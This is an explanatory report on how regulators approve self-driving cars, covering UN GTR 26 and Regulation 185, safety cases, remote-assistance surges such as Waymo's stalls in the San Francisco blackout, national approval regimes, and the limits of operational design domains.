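Pulling over is often the better choice because it clears the road. Here the car pulled over to reach a minimal risk condition, but the movement made the woman's injuries worse. The system could not assess that danger because it had not detected that she was under the car.

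Koopman argues that the taxi should at least have needed permission from remote staff before moving again, since it had just been tracking a pedestrian and then lost her. That rule would probably have helped in this crash, but as a general rule it would leave cars waiting in traffic after minor collisions until someone answered.

Cruise also described the first impact as unavoidable. Koopman disagrees, citing the technical investigation's finding that the taxi would have missed her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the company had met with officials the morning after the crash and not told them that the taxi had dragged her.

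### The San Francisco power failure

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed.

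Waymo (2026) stated in a filing to California's utilities commission, which issues permits for paid rides, that cars sending these requests waited for an answer. Answers came promptly for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed the usual volume, and some cars stood at junctions while they waited. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

In its letter to Markey a few weeks later, Waymo stressed that its cars keep making their own decisions while a request is open. Both accounts can be true, because the cars sent different kinds of request. But a car that requested confirmation at a dark junction needed the answer in order to move.

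Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Some stops had ordinary causes, such as congestion. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself, and staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the rest. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 retrievals. It also refers to more than 1,500 stalled taxis, but it seems to have confused stops with cars.

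A few badly placed cars did much of the known harm. In SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city reports that:

- a stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes
- two others obstructed fire crews, one of them at the substation fire itself
- stopped Waymos blocked public transport vehicles in seven incidents, delaying one vehicle by 41 minutes
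- emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold

The city says these records are incomplete because its staff put emergencies before paperwork. It also cannot fully separate the effects of the stopped cars from those of the power failure.

Stopped cars can also block each other, as Bryant Walker Smith observed of some driverless taxis in a commentary for Stanford CIS. An agent may therefore need to move the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each request separately.

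Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in these requests, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer of them. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that city supervisors doubted the promised changes were enough. The changes deal with dark traffic lights, but an earthquake could disrupt the cars in many other ways. Extra staff also cannot help a car they cannot reach, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power failure disrupted mobile networks.

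### When every car needs help at once

If each car in a fleet of 1,000 sends one request every five hours, the fleet sends 200 requests an hour. If each request occupies an agent for one minute, that is enough work to keep about three agents busy. If the requests are also independent, more than ten will be active at once less than 0.1% of the time, so ten agents are enough.

Now suppose the lights go out and all 1,000 cars send a request within ten minutes. Answering the requests as they arrive takes 100 agents. With only ten agents, the last car waits about 90 minutes and the average wait is about 45. The delay occurs because a shared cause makes the requests arrive together, even though the cars drive as well as they did before.

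Covering one post around the clock takes about 4.2 people working 40 hours a week. A company with 100 posts would therefore need about 420 employees, most of whom would have little to do on a normal day. A company that serves many cities can share its agents between them, which helps more in a power failure that affects one city than in a storm that covers half the country.

The cost of extending a domain therefore depends on whether the new condition affects cars one at a time or all together. Double-parked lorries cause scattered requests for help, which a small team can handle, but snow affects every car in a city at once. If snow made each car request help, an operator would have to staff for the peak, withdraw the cars before the snow arrived, or improve the system until it seldom needed help. Withdrawing the cars is the cheapest option, but it leaves snow outside the domain in practice.

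San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the size of an operator's fleet and service area. This is sensible because doubling the fleet doubles the number of cars that a single power failure can stop, even if each car's crash rate stays the same.

Remote driving needs even more staff, because it occupies one person per car for as long as it lasts. If each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly trips included ten minutes of remote driving through streets the system could not handle, an average of about 400 people would have to be driving at any moment. Waymo's whole remote assistance service had about 70 people on duty.

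## What do regulators approve, if not a level?

Most regulators that approve automated driving do so for a particular feature in a particular vehicle, for use in a declared operational design domain. They decide largely on evidence that the manufacturer supplies. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) and UN Regulation No. 185, which a United Nations forum adopted on 24 June 2026, set out this approach in the most detail. Neither rule sorts systems by SAE level.

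### Two rules under two treaties

The two rules have the same technical requirements but different legal effects. Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members can grant type approvals and recognise each other's. GTR 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that also includes countries without type approval, such as the United States. GTR 26 is binding in a country only after that country writes it into national law.

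NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member of the 1998 agreement is expected to start that process, and that a country that cannot adopt the rule must explain why in writing. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* predicts that the United States "almost certainly will not" copy the text into its regulations. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) says Canada is likely to update its own standards in the coming years.

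Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) formally notified the members of the 1958 agreement that the regulation will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object, so the earliest it can take effect is the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had forecast that the regulation would take effect within about a month of the vote.

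### Features with and without a fallback user

The rules divide features into two classes. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle-security company, explains that an ADSF-1 feature needs a "fallback user" who can resume driving on request, and an ADSF-2 feature does not. This division is close to the one between Levels 3 and 4. The rules don't separate Level 4 from Level 5, because the two differ only in their domain and every feature has to declare a domain. The guidance on the rules defines a feature as an application of an automated driving system "designed specifically for use within an Operational Design Domain" (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, from a register of UN vehicle documents).

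Some American officials wanted to keep using the levels. AAMVA (2026), the association of the agencies that register vehicles and license drivers, suggested that a recognised authority should evaluate each system, designate it Level 3, 4 or 5, and enter the result in a worldwide registry. It also asked for testable criteria to distinguish Level 3 from Level 4. SAE International holds that no set of tests can establish a level, so the authority would have to rely on the manufacturer's account of its own design. The registry could still help police at the roadside find out whether the person in the driver's seat is supposed to be ready to take over.

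### What the manufacturer has to produce

In March 2026 Japan's representative told the forum that the rules depend less on fixed tests with pass marks than on how the manufacturer manages safety, argues for it and monitors it afterwards, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A manufacturer needs:

- a safety management system, meaning company procedures for controlling risk from development until the vehicles leave service
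- a safety case for the automated driving system
- test results from simulation, closed tracks and public roads
- a process for monitoring the vehicles in use and reporting safety problems to the authorities
- a recorder in each vehicle, called a data storage system for automated driving

Auditors examine the safety management system, which covers who is responsible for a decision, how staff stay competent, how suppliers pass on safety information and similar matters. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents US carmakers, objects that regulating a company's procedures does not set a minimum standard for its cars. That is true, but some faults are easier to prevent through procedures than through a test of the finished car. Waymo's school-bus fault, for example, came from a software update, so a test of the previous version would have missed it. An auditor could have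 asked how the company rechecks old behaviour after every update.

No single kind of test is enough. Simulation can run a dangerous situation thousands of times, but the results are only as accurate as its model of the sensors and other people. Track tests use real hardware in a few staged situations. Road tests include unplanned situations, but few rare ones. Manufacturers therefore have to show that their simulations are credible and understand where the results stop being reliable.

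Authorities can also run their own confirmatory tests. Suppose an authority stages a lane closure 100 times and the car responds correctly every time. By the rule of three, the car could still fail 3% of the time. Such tests can expose a false claim about common failures but cannot measure rare failures.

Rare failures should come to light in service, but crashes are a late signal, so regulators are also looking for measurements that give earlier warning. The European Commission tested several on an American collection of recorded driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, GlobalAutoRegs reports. The best was the distance to the vehicle ahead. It scored 0.883, meaning it would distinguish a randomly chosen crash from a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time, where chance is 50%. Most alarms would still be false because normal driving is so much more common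 than crashes, but the measurement could help a company compare successive software versions.

The recorder in each vehicle logs when a feature starts and stops, when it leaves its domain and when it begins a fallback. It also stores the vehicle's motion and sensor information around events such as collisions (GlobalAutoRegs). A May 2026 proposal for GTR 26 would require the recorder to keep images from seven seconds before such an event to seven seconds after (GlobalAutoRegs).

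### How a safety case works

A safety case starts with a broad claim, namely that a system poses no unreasonable risk in a stated use, and divides it into narrower ones until each is small enough to support with evidence. Take a company that wants to add freeways to its domain and claims that its cars pose no unreasonable risk to road workers there. The claim might rest on four others:

1. The cars' maps include most planned closures. The evidence is a comparison of the maps with closures that inspectors found on the road.
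2. The cars recognise the remaining closures from cones and signs. The evidence is a set of simulations, track tests and supervised drives.
3. A car that enters a closed lane anyway soon notices, slows down and leaves safely. The evidence is a further set of tests.
4. The company detects such entries within hours and can keep its cars off freeways. The evidence is a record of drills and past incidents.

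Suppose the fleet meets one closure every 1,000 freeway miles, the maps include 90% of them, and the cars recognise 99% of the rest. One closure in 1,000 is then neither mapped nor recognised, so a car enters a closed lane once every million freeway miles. If the maps include only half of the closures, a car enters a closed lane once every 200,000 miles.

A reviewer should ask whether the two checks fail independently. A crew that closes a lane in a hurry may neither publish the closure nor put out enough cones. Both checks could then fail together, and entries would be more frequent than the estimated one per million miles. The authority must also decide whether one entry per million miles is a reasonable risk, and the UN rules give no number to compare it with.

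*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) proposes developing the safety argument for automated driving alongside the system and revising the two together. It argues that manufacturers can no longer just collect the documents they already have and call them an argument, a practice that can produce a weak safety case. Its case study concerns safe operation at the limits of the domain. It uses Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that connects each claim to its supporting arguments and evidence.

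UL 4600, from the American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories, is a separate standard for this kind of work. Koopman was the standard's main author. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the 2023 edition as covering the development of safety cases and the assurance of whole systems. The standard lists hazards and topics that a safety case has to address, so that a manufacturer cannot leave one out by oversight. It does not set a maximum crash rate or prescribe a driving test. A safety case can therefore meet UL 4600 for a very small domain, but would need new evidence for a larger one.

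### Duties at the edge of the domain

According to Sidley, a manufacturer must describe the domain's geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather and lighting, and the other traffic the system can handle. GlobalAutoRegs summarises guidance that each safety case must fit the features it covers and their domains. An approval for dry motorways therefore does not show that a car is safe on city streets, even if it uses the same computer and cameras there.

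The draft guidance on operation outside the domain covers both a feature that "activates" there and a "failure to meet the ODD conditions" (GlobalAutoRegs). The second phrase replaced "violation". The change makes sense because a car does nothing wrong when snow begins to fall, and what matters is how it responds.

Under an SAE proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), features of both classes that leave their domain must "aim to" stop the vehicle in a safe place and obey traffic rules while doing so. A feature with a fallback user can hand over to that user instead, but if the user does not respond, it must reach a mitigated risk condition, the UN's term for what J3016 calls a minimal risk condition. The words "aim to" allow for cases where no safe place is within reach. In its rules for driver assistance, the UN uses "shall" for requirements that a system must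 always meet.

The rules specify when a car must reach this condition, but not how it gets there or its exact final state. Under the guidance, the car should be fully stopped with the parking brake on, perhaps with its hazard lights flashing (GlobalAutoRegs).

The January draft of GTR 26 also included a duty after a collision, which the Alliance for Automotive Innovation quotes as "remaining stationary unless directed by a road safety agent". A rule like this would have prohibited the Cruise taxi from pulling over after its collision. The Alliance points out that in some parts of the United States an agent may take a long time to arrive, and a car that waits in a fast lane is a hazard.

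All the duties that begin when a car leaves its domain depend on the car detecting that it has left. If it does not, its recorder will not log the exit, and the authority will most likely find out from reports by road workers, police and other drivers.

### The competent and careful driver

The draft's general safety requirement was that the system perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". The UK government's *Revised monitoring and control tests and assessment of ALKS against those tests* quotes similar words from the earlier UN rules for Level 3 motorway systems.

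The competent and careful driver is a different standard from the human benchmark in Waymo's crash comparisons. That benchmark is an average of all drivers, while the competent and careful driver is an ideal with no crash record. A fleet can do well by one standard and badly by the other. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than the average driver, but they have repeatedly driven into closed freeway lanes, which a competent and careful driver would not do.

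Companies and governments disagree about how to apply the standard. Guidance that the United Kingdom proposed on 31 May 2026 allows two approaches (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). In a behaviour-based approach, the manufacturer works out what a careful driver does, such as slowing down beside a parked bus, and checks that the system does the same. In a reference-driver approach, the manufacturer compares the system with a model of a driver or with data from real drivers.

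A simple model of a reference driver needs only a reaction time and a braking rate. For example, if the driver takes one second to react and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 50 km/h stops in about 28 metres, so the system would be expected to avoid a pedestrian who steps into the road 30 metres ahead. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the driver needs about 35 metres, so a system that hits the same pedestrian would still meet the standard. The extra half second changes the result, and there is no agreed source for the right reaction time. The model also leaves out the caution of a careful driver, who might have seen the pedestrian on the pavement and already slowed down.

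A later version of the guidance lets manufacturers combine approaches and does not treat any of them as better (GlobalAutoRegs). Manufacturers must explain their choice and allow for national differences. This flexibility is useful because a delivery robot and a motorway lorry need different comparisons, but it also lets two manufacturers claim to match the competent and careful driver after measuring different things.

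The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants regulators to drop the comparison with a competent driver until someone can measure it, and to rely meanwhile on the other general principle in the rules, the absence of unreasonable risk. That principle has no number attached either, so the change would not make the standard easier to measure. With the comparison, an inspector can at least ask a concrete question about a particular crash.

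Britain had this debate earlier, when a report by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission considered three standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, and safer than the average driver. Some of the people they consulted thought all three were too low. Others asked who would bear the risk, since a system could reduce total deaths while increasing the danger to, say, cyclists. That increase would show only in figures broken down by type of road user.

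### What the rules leave for later

Governments have already planned a second phase of work with at least two rounds of amendments, and the final drafts are due by January 2029 (GlobalAutoRegs). The forum may adopt the guidance document in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

One gap is that manufacturers do not describe domains in a common way. If one excludes "heavy rain" and another excludes more than 0.77 centimetres an hour, authorities, police and customers cannot easily tell which has the wider domain. ISO 34503 already supplies a vocabulary, and the Alliance cites this as a reason not to add further requirements. But companies that share a vocabulary can still choose different limits for rain and state them with different precision.

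Papers from an October 2026 meeting in Sydney list other gaps, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs:

- The United Kingdom wants common terms for remote support, and possibly new requirements for how a system behaves when the support it expects does not arrive. Waymo's cars were in that position at dark junctions in San Francisco.
- Japan wants to examine systems that use a single AI model for the whole driving task. Investigators may be unable to find out why such a system made a decision, or to reproduce it.
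- Britain also found requirements in Regulation No. 185 with no matching provision for assessing them, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement.
- Britain and its approval authority are considering whether a supplier could get approval for a driving system separately from the car, as tyre makers do for tyres. This would avoid repeating the assessment for every model, but could leave it unclear whether the supplier or the carmaker is responsible.

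Separate working lists also include the question of when a software update is large enough to need a new assessment, and a review of how countries recognise each other's approvals (GlobalAutoRegs). Both affect the domain, because a manufacturer can enlarge it with an update, and an approval granted in a country that drives on the right may be less applicable in one that drives on the left. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement by the international motoring federation, calls the rules a beginning and not "the definitive validation of this technology".

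### How national approvals differ

| Jurisdiction | What the authority approves | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | A vehicle type for one of three listed uses | In force, with a limit on numbers except for parking |
| Great Britain | A vehicle, its named features, and where and when they may drive | Act passed in 2024, not yet fully in force |
| Germany | The vehicle first, then each operating area | In force |
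| California | A company's testing or public service in a declared domain | In force, revised in 2026 |
| United States (federal) | Nothing in advance, because makers certify their own vehicles | No national standard for automated driving |
| China | A vehicle type, with requirements for Levels 3 and 4 | Applies to new types from July 2027 |

The EU has had rules for fully automated vehicles since *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). They cover vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area, vehicles that run on a predefined route between two hubs, and automated valet parking. A manufacturer could originally register no more than 1,500 vehicles of a type each year. A fleet as large as Waymo's would take about three years to build at that rate. The limit reduces the harm from a mistaken approval, but it also slows the collection of mileage that could show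 whether the approval was mistaken.

In March 2026 the EU lifted the limit for automated parking, where speeds are low. The European Commission's amendment also redefined valet parking as a feature that works "within an operational design domain". Authorities have needed help applying the regulation, so the European Commission (2025) published a first interpretation in 2024 and two supplements in 2025. The second supplement covers the authorities' own tests and the operational design domain.

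Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a "self-driving test". A vehicle passes if it has a feature designed to drive it without a person monitoring the road, and that feature can do so safely and legally in the intended places and circumstances. The government must publish safety principles that aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In 2025 it announced plans to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

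The Act also changes who is to blame. A "user in charge" is a person in a position to take over, and the state cannot prosecute them for how the car drives while an authorised feature is engaged. If the car runs a red light, the authorised company is responsible. The immunity ends if the car issues a takeover request and the time allowed runs out. The user is then legally responsible for the driving, even if they are among the minority who need longer to take over.

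Under a 2021 German law, the Federal Motor Transport Authority approves a driverless vehicle, and a state authority then approves the area where it will operate. Every vehicle also needs a technical supervisor, a person who can switch the system off remotely or permit a manoeuvre it has proposed. To enter a new district, an operator needs a new area approval even if the vehicle has not changed. This requirement fits the evidence that crash records predict safety on new roads only as far as those roads resemble the old ones. However, it adds paperwork, and a local official may know the junctions well but have little ability to check the software.

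California's DMV issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and public use, and the utilities commission issues its own for paid rides. Permits apply to a declared domain, and the DMV can withdraw part of it, as it did when it barred Waymo from freeways. The state has also begun to prepare for privately owned driverless cars. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for its revised rules adds the term "end user" for someone who owns or leases an autonomous vehicle but did not make it.

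Under US federal law, by contrast, a manufacturer certifies that its own vehicle meets federal standards and can then sell it without asking permission. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* describes research into how 81 of those standards apply to vehicles with automated driving systems. The standards cover features like brakes, lights and crash protection, and none tests whether a system can drive. NHTSA can order a recall once it finds a safety defect, so federal oversight of driving ability comes mostly after sale.

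Congress may change this. In February 2026 Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act, which would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace many of the states' differing rules. NHTSA is also updating its guidance, which will remain voluntary. It plans chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and roadworks, and is taking comments until 31 July 2027.

China published a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. It applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later (GlobalAutoRegs). China's representative told a UN meeting that the standard builds on the UN draft but is more detailed. It also keeps the levels, which determine the requirements a vehicle must meet. For example, a Level 3 system must be able to change lanes on its way to a stop if the user does not take over. This is a sensible use of the levels, since systems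 at different levels need different safeguards.

### Objections to approving an argument

Critics complain that the UN rules set no numerical threshold. The draft required that a system's driving "shall not cause" collisions, which the Alliance for Automotive Innovation considers impossible to guarantee. But it set no numerical limit on crashes, near misses or failed tests, so two authorities could read the same safety case and reach opposite conclusions.

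The usual reply is that nobody knows enough to set the number. The Alliance quotes NHTSA's 2025 admission that the data, methods and metrics for such standards "do not yet exist". A threshold based on deaths would also be useless before a system goes on sale, because the maker would first have to drive, without a death, the 275 million miles Kalra and Paddock calculated. A single national figure would favour systems with easy domains, since a slow shuttle on an empty road could meet it despite driving badly.

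These are good reasons not to set one crash rate for every system, but they do not rule out using numbers. An authority could ask each manufacturer to state in advance how often it expects a car to enter a closed lane, miss a red light or stop in a dangerous place, and suspend the feature if the actual rate is much higher. The safety case already provides the expected rates, and the monitoring duty provides the actual ones.

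The evidence also comes mainly from the company that wants the approval. AAMVA asked for independent third parties to review every safety case and for companies to publish summaries. The draft required an independent review but, according to the Alliance, did not specify whether the reviewer had to come from outside the company. The Alliance would like to allow internal reviewers from a separate part of the organisation, arguing that outside reviewers are scarce and would see trade secrets.

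Regulators have to depend on the manufacturer to some extent, since only the manufacturer has the software, the test logs and the engineers who understand them. Regulators can check samples of the evidence through audits and confirmatory tests. But the Alliance also contends, as an argument against approval before sale, that no country yet has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the rules require. If the Alliance is right, regulators could approve a weak safety case without noticing, at least in the first years.

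In the United States, lawyers for injured people can demand a company's internal documents, and the Alliance fears that they would use a safety case as an admission that the company knew of a risk. It wants legal protection for such analyses. Engineers may hesitate to write down the weaknesses a reviewer most needs to know about if there is no protection, but too much protection might prevent the public from ever learning that a company had foreseen a crash and judged the risk acceptable.

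## Could an approval cover roads outside the declared domain?

An approval could cover conditions outside the declared operational design domain only if someone showed that the system's good driving does not depend on the test conditions. Nobody has shown this for any self-driving system. An authority can add new conditions to the domain one at a time, or require a car to detect unfamiliar conditions and stop safely, but neither would certify that the car drives well wherever it goes.

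### The missing premise

An authority may have good evidence that a system drives acceptably on city streets without snow. To conclude from this that the system will drive acceptably in snow, the authority must also assume that whatever makes it drive well on clear streets works on snowy ones.

The premise is easy to defend for two suburbs of Phoenix with the same kinds of junctions, signs and weather. But unless someone specifies the new conditions, nobody can say what would have to stay the same.

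Testing the system in snow would make the premise unnecessary. But the authority could then add snow to the declared domain, so an approval for undeclared conditions matters only where such test evidence is missing.

Random sampling would partly solve this problem. If a fleet drove 10 million miles chosen at random from all American driving, its crash rate would be an estimate of its average rate across the country, and nobody would have to list the conditions. Operators don't choose their miles that way, and even this sample would reveal little about rare conditions. If ice storms made up 0.01% of the miles, the fleet would drive only 1,000 miles in them. Even if it had no crashes in those miles, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its crash rate in ice storms at 3,000 per million miles.

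### Why Level 5 does not supply it

A Level 5 system's domain has no limits. SAE International defines the level as the "sustained and unconditional" performance of the whole driving task and the fallback. But like every level, Level 5 describes what a system is designed to do, so the label is no evidence that a car that drives well in Phoenix will also drive well in Buffalo.

Kim and colleagues point out that the definition of "unconditional" operation is limited to one region and to what a typical driver could manage there. SAE International concedes that unconditional operation, taken literally, might be "impossible to achieve".

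An examiner would also have no list of conditions to test. Whether a typical driver can reasonably cross a mountain pass on packed snow is a matter of opinion, and drivers in Minnesota and Florida would probably disagree.

### The driving-licence argument

If a short driving test is enough for people, perhaps it should be enough for software. A learner who passes a test on a few local roads is then licensed to drive anywhere in the country, in any weather. Someone who passed in Miami may legally drive across the Rocky Mountains in January without ever having seen snow.

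In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) explain why the driving test works for people even though it does not examine how a candidate would handle a new and confusing situation. Licensing deals with that indirectly, through a minimum age, supervised instruction and an official's brief look at how the candidate behaves. Authorities accept this because they have long experience of human abilities and because drivers must carry insurance. Koopman and Wagner see no equivalent way to assess a machine's maturity of judgement by testing alone.

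A 12-year-old who drives faultlessly still can't get a licence. *Using a Driving Test as a Safety Metric (Metrics Episode 4)* (2020) treats age as a proxy for responsibility and the ability to handle surprises. People are moderately good at noticing when they don't understand a situation, while machine learning is "notoriously bad" at it.

Many jurisdictions issue graduated licences, which let new drivers drive at night or at high speed only after practice in easier conditions, as *How might Driver Licensing and Vehicle Registration evolve* (2022) describes. In the University of Michigan's *Driver's licenses for self-driving cars?*, Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle argue that this reasoning fails for self-driving cars, because a car either has the hardware and software for a situation or it does not, and experience elsewhere will not help.

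Sivak and Schoettle's claim is too strong for a system that learns, since training on cyclists in Phoenix probably helps a car recognise cyclists in Denver. But they are right about equipment, because training can't add missing hardware such as a camera heater.

They nevertheless want self-driving cars to pass a licensing test, partly because sensors, maps and software differ between manufacturers. A car that could not handle night or snow would get a provisional licence that excluded both. It could get a full licence after an upgrade by passing an unrestricted test. The provisional licence would in effect define an operational design domain. Justifying the full licence would require the missing premise, unless the test included every condition that mattered.

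Henry Liu, another University of Michigan researcher, also wants a driver's test for automated cars. He told Fortune (2024) that a test would keep poorly performing vehicles off the road and might reduce resistance from cities, but acknowledged that no test could prevent every crash. Koopman accepts that a road test is useful, provided there is also evidence of sound engineering.

Some parts of licensing suit software better than people. Every car with the same hardware and software version should drive much the same way, so one test result can apply to thousands of cars. An examiner can also test software in far more scenarios than a human learner, and repeat the tests after every update.

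But uniformity also means that every car shares the same errors. Suppose a weakness causes one crash every 100,000 snowy miles. A person with that weakness who drove 500 snowy miles a year would have such a crash about once in 200 years. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 100 miles on a snowy day, would average one every day it snowed.

The licence is also weaker evidence than the argument assumes, because it allows the driver from Miami to drive in snow without showing that she can. States accept the risk because they have decades of experience with drivers like her, most of whom slow down and cope. They have no comparable experience with driverless software in snow.

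### Approval by competency

An authority could approve a list of skills instead of a list of places. The most detailed recent proposal, *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, comes from three engineers at Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks. It lists 21 items:

- eight for motorways, including merging and responding to a vehicle that cuts in
- eight for city streets, including stopping at signals and turning left across oncoming traffic
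- five for freight depots, including aligning the truck with a loading bay

In the proposal, a behaviour is an action described without reference to conditions, such as changing lanes to avoid an obstacle. A competency adds the conditions and a pass mark, for example changing lanes in rain at 105 km/h with a two-second gap in the target lane. An approval based on competencies would therefore still apply only to stated conditions.

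The method combines each behaviour with six groups of conditions, including road shape, temporary changes such as roadworks, weather and digital data. In the worked example, a car changes lanes at night in rain while another vehicle cuts in, with 1.5 seconds left before a collision. Rain and darkness raise the minimum safe gap, here by an illustrative 20%. The method's main advantage over a general claim that the car drives well is that it shows an authority which tests to repeat when a condition changes.

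However, even with only five settings for each of the six groups, there are 15,625 combinations, or 328,125 when multiplied by 21 behaviours. Running each of these once for ten minutes would take over six years of continuous track testing, although many, such as docking at motorway speed, would make no sense. Simulation is much faster, but somebody would have to show that it models snow or spray accurately.

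According to the paper, there is no public measure of how much of this space a set of tests covers. The paper also found no formal specification of the transitions between behaviours, such as moving from a motorway into city traffic. None of the list's 21 entries is specifically for flooded roads or police hand signals, although both led to recalls of Waymo's cars in 2026. The paper calls the list illustrative and says it is not a standard.

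### Enlarging the domain step by step

An authority can also start with a small domain, watch how the cars perform, and expand it if they do well. This addresses a problem that Koopman and Wagner describe as circular. Only large-scale driving can reduce the uncertainty about a system's safety, but that uncertainty is a reason not to allow it.

Their solution is to require a reasonable expectation of safety before release, based on testing, simulation and sound engineering, followed by strict monitoring. The company must investigate near misses as well as crashes, because waiting for several deaths would be unacceptable. They also warn companies not to lower their standards before release on the grounds that they can fix faults later.

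The steps can follow each other quickly. Lambert (2026) reports that Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in five cities within one week in October. In California the steps involve two agencies. The DMV approved a larger domain for Waymo on 21 November 2025, and the company then asked the utilities commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan dated January 2026.

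Steps can also be reversed. *Waymo pauses robotaxi service in Dallas amid weather, safety concerns* (KERA News, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its Dallas service in May 2026, three months after launch, citing flash floods in several places. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company also paused service there in November, after several of its taxis could not get through flooded streets and held up traffic.

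Waymo paused service again across the Bay Area the following week, this time before the storms arrived (ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026)). It had learned from the first storm, but only after its cars blocked streets in a city where they had driven for years.

Square miles are also a poor measure of how much new evidence an expansion needs. Adding a suburb may require little if its streets resemble those already covered, but driving in snow for the first time may require a great deal, even on streets already in the service area.

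Rare events are the main weakness of this approach. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of dangerous event, each of which happens once every 100 million miles on average. After 100 million miles, a fleet would not have encountered about 370 of them. Together, those 370 would occur about 3.7 times per million miles. If each occurrence caused an injury crash, the crash rate from these events alone would roughly equal the human benchmark for the areas Waymo reports.

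Careful enlargement makes surprises less harmful, but it only ever approves the next step. It never supports a claim about all the remaining roads.

### Approving the response to unfamiliar conditions

A more modest approval would require the car only to recognise when undeclared conditions are unfamiliar and reach a safe place, not to drive well in them. For instance, an authority might not know how well a system drives in volcanic ash, but could accept it if the car reliably detected the ash and pulled over.

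Authorities could test this with scenes they keep secret from the manufacturer. If a car responded safely in 300 out of 300 such scenes, the rule of three would put its failure rate at no more than about 1%. But the test is meant to cover situations nobody anticipated, and the 1% limit would apply only to scenes like those the examiners thought of.

A measure for part of this already exists. According to *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, SAE's J3237 metrics include one for a system's failure to recognise the limits of its domain. It is a white-box metric, so an authority would need the system's internal data to compute it.

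Koopman and Wagner list recognition as a basic source of uncertainty, because nobody has a general way to ensure that a car will detect that it has left its domain when it meets something unforeseen. A human driver would probably see a wet-concrete warning sign and keep off the concrete, but a researcher interviewed by the Star Tribune doubts that a self-driving car would always read the sign.

Stopping can also block the road, as it did on San Francisco's flooded streets. If the car has to travel another 200 metres to find a good place to stop, it does so in conditions it was not designed for.

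Even so, this is the most useful requirement an authority could set for a car outside its declared domain, because it gives people on those roads some protection without implying that the car can drive there.

### Making the operator pay

Unlike the other approaches, liability requires no advance judgement of how well the car drives. If the operator must pay for every injury its cars cause, it has a reason to keep them off roads they cannot handle. In MPR News' *Waymo is coming to Minneapolis* (2025), two University of Minnesota researchers discuss a shift towards product liability, under which manufacturers pay for defects.

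Compulsory insurance would add an outside check. An insurer that charged five times as much for driving in snow would be staking money on its own estimate of the danger. But insurers also price from past claims. Swiss Re's favourable figures for Waymo come from cities with little or no snow, so an insurer asked to cover the first winter in Denver would lack the same premise as the authority.

Making operators pay for crashes does not keep the crash rate acceptable. Suppose an operator earns $1 a mile before crash costs, and each injury crash costs it $100,000. It would break even at 10 injury crashes per million miles, more than two and a half times the human benchmark. Actual damages could be far higher, and bad publicity also costs money. But the crash rate at which the operator starts losing money would still depend on prices and court awards, not on how much danger the public should accept.

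A small company can also go bankrupt before it pays compensation, and much of the harm never becomes a claim. For example, a taxi that delays an ambulance may cost its operator nothing. Liability works best alongside an approval, as it does for human drivers, who need both insurance and a licence.

### From Phoenix to Denver

An operator whose system is approved in Phoenix might apply to run it in Denver, including when it snows. Waymo's expansion is close to this case. The company opened its Denver service to the public on 1 September 2026, with dozens of cars in a 60-square-mile area, The Colorado Sun reports. Denver gets about 56 inches of snow a year. Nashville, the coldest city Waymo served before, gets less than five, according to TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*.

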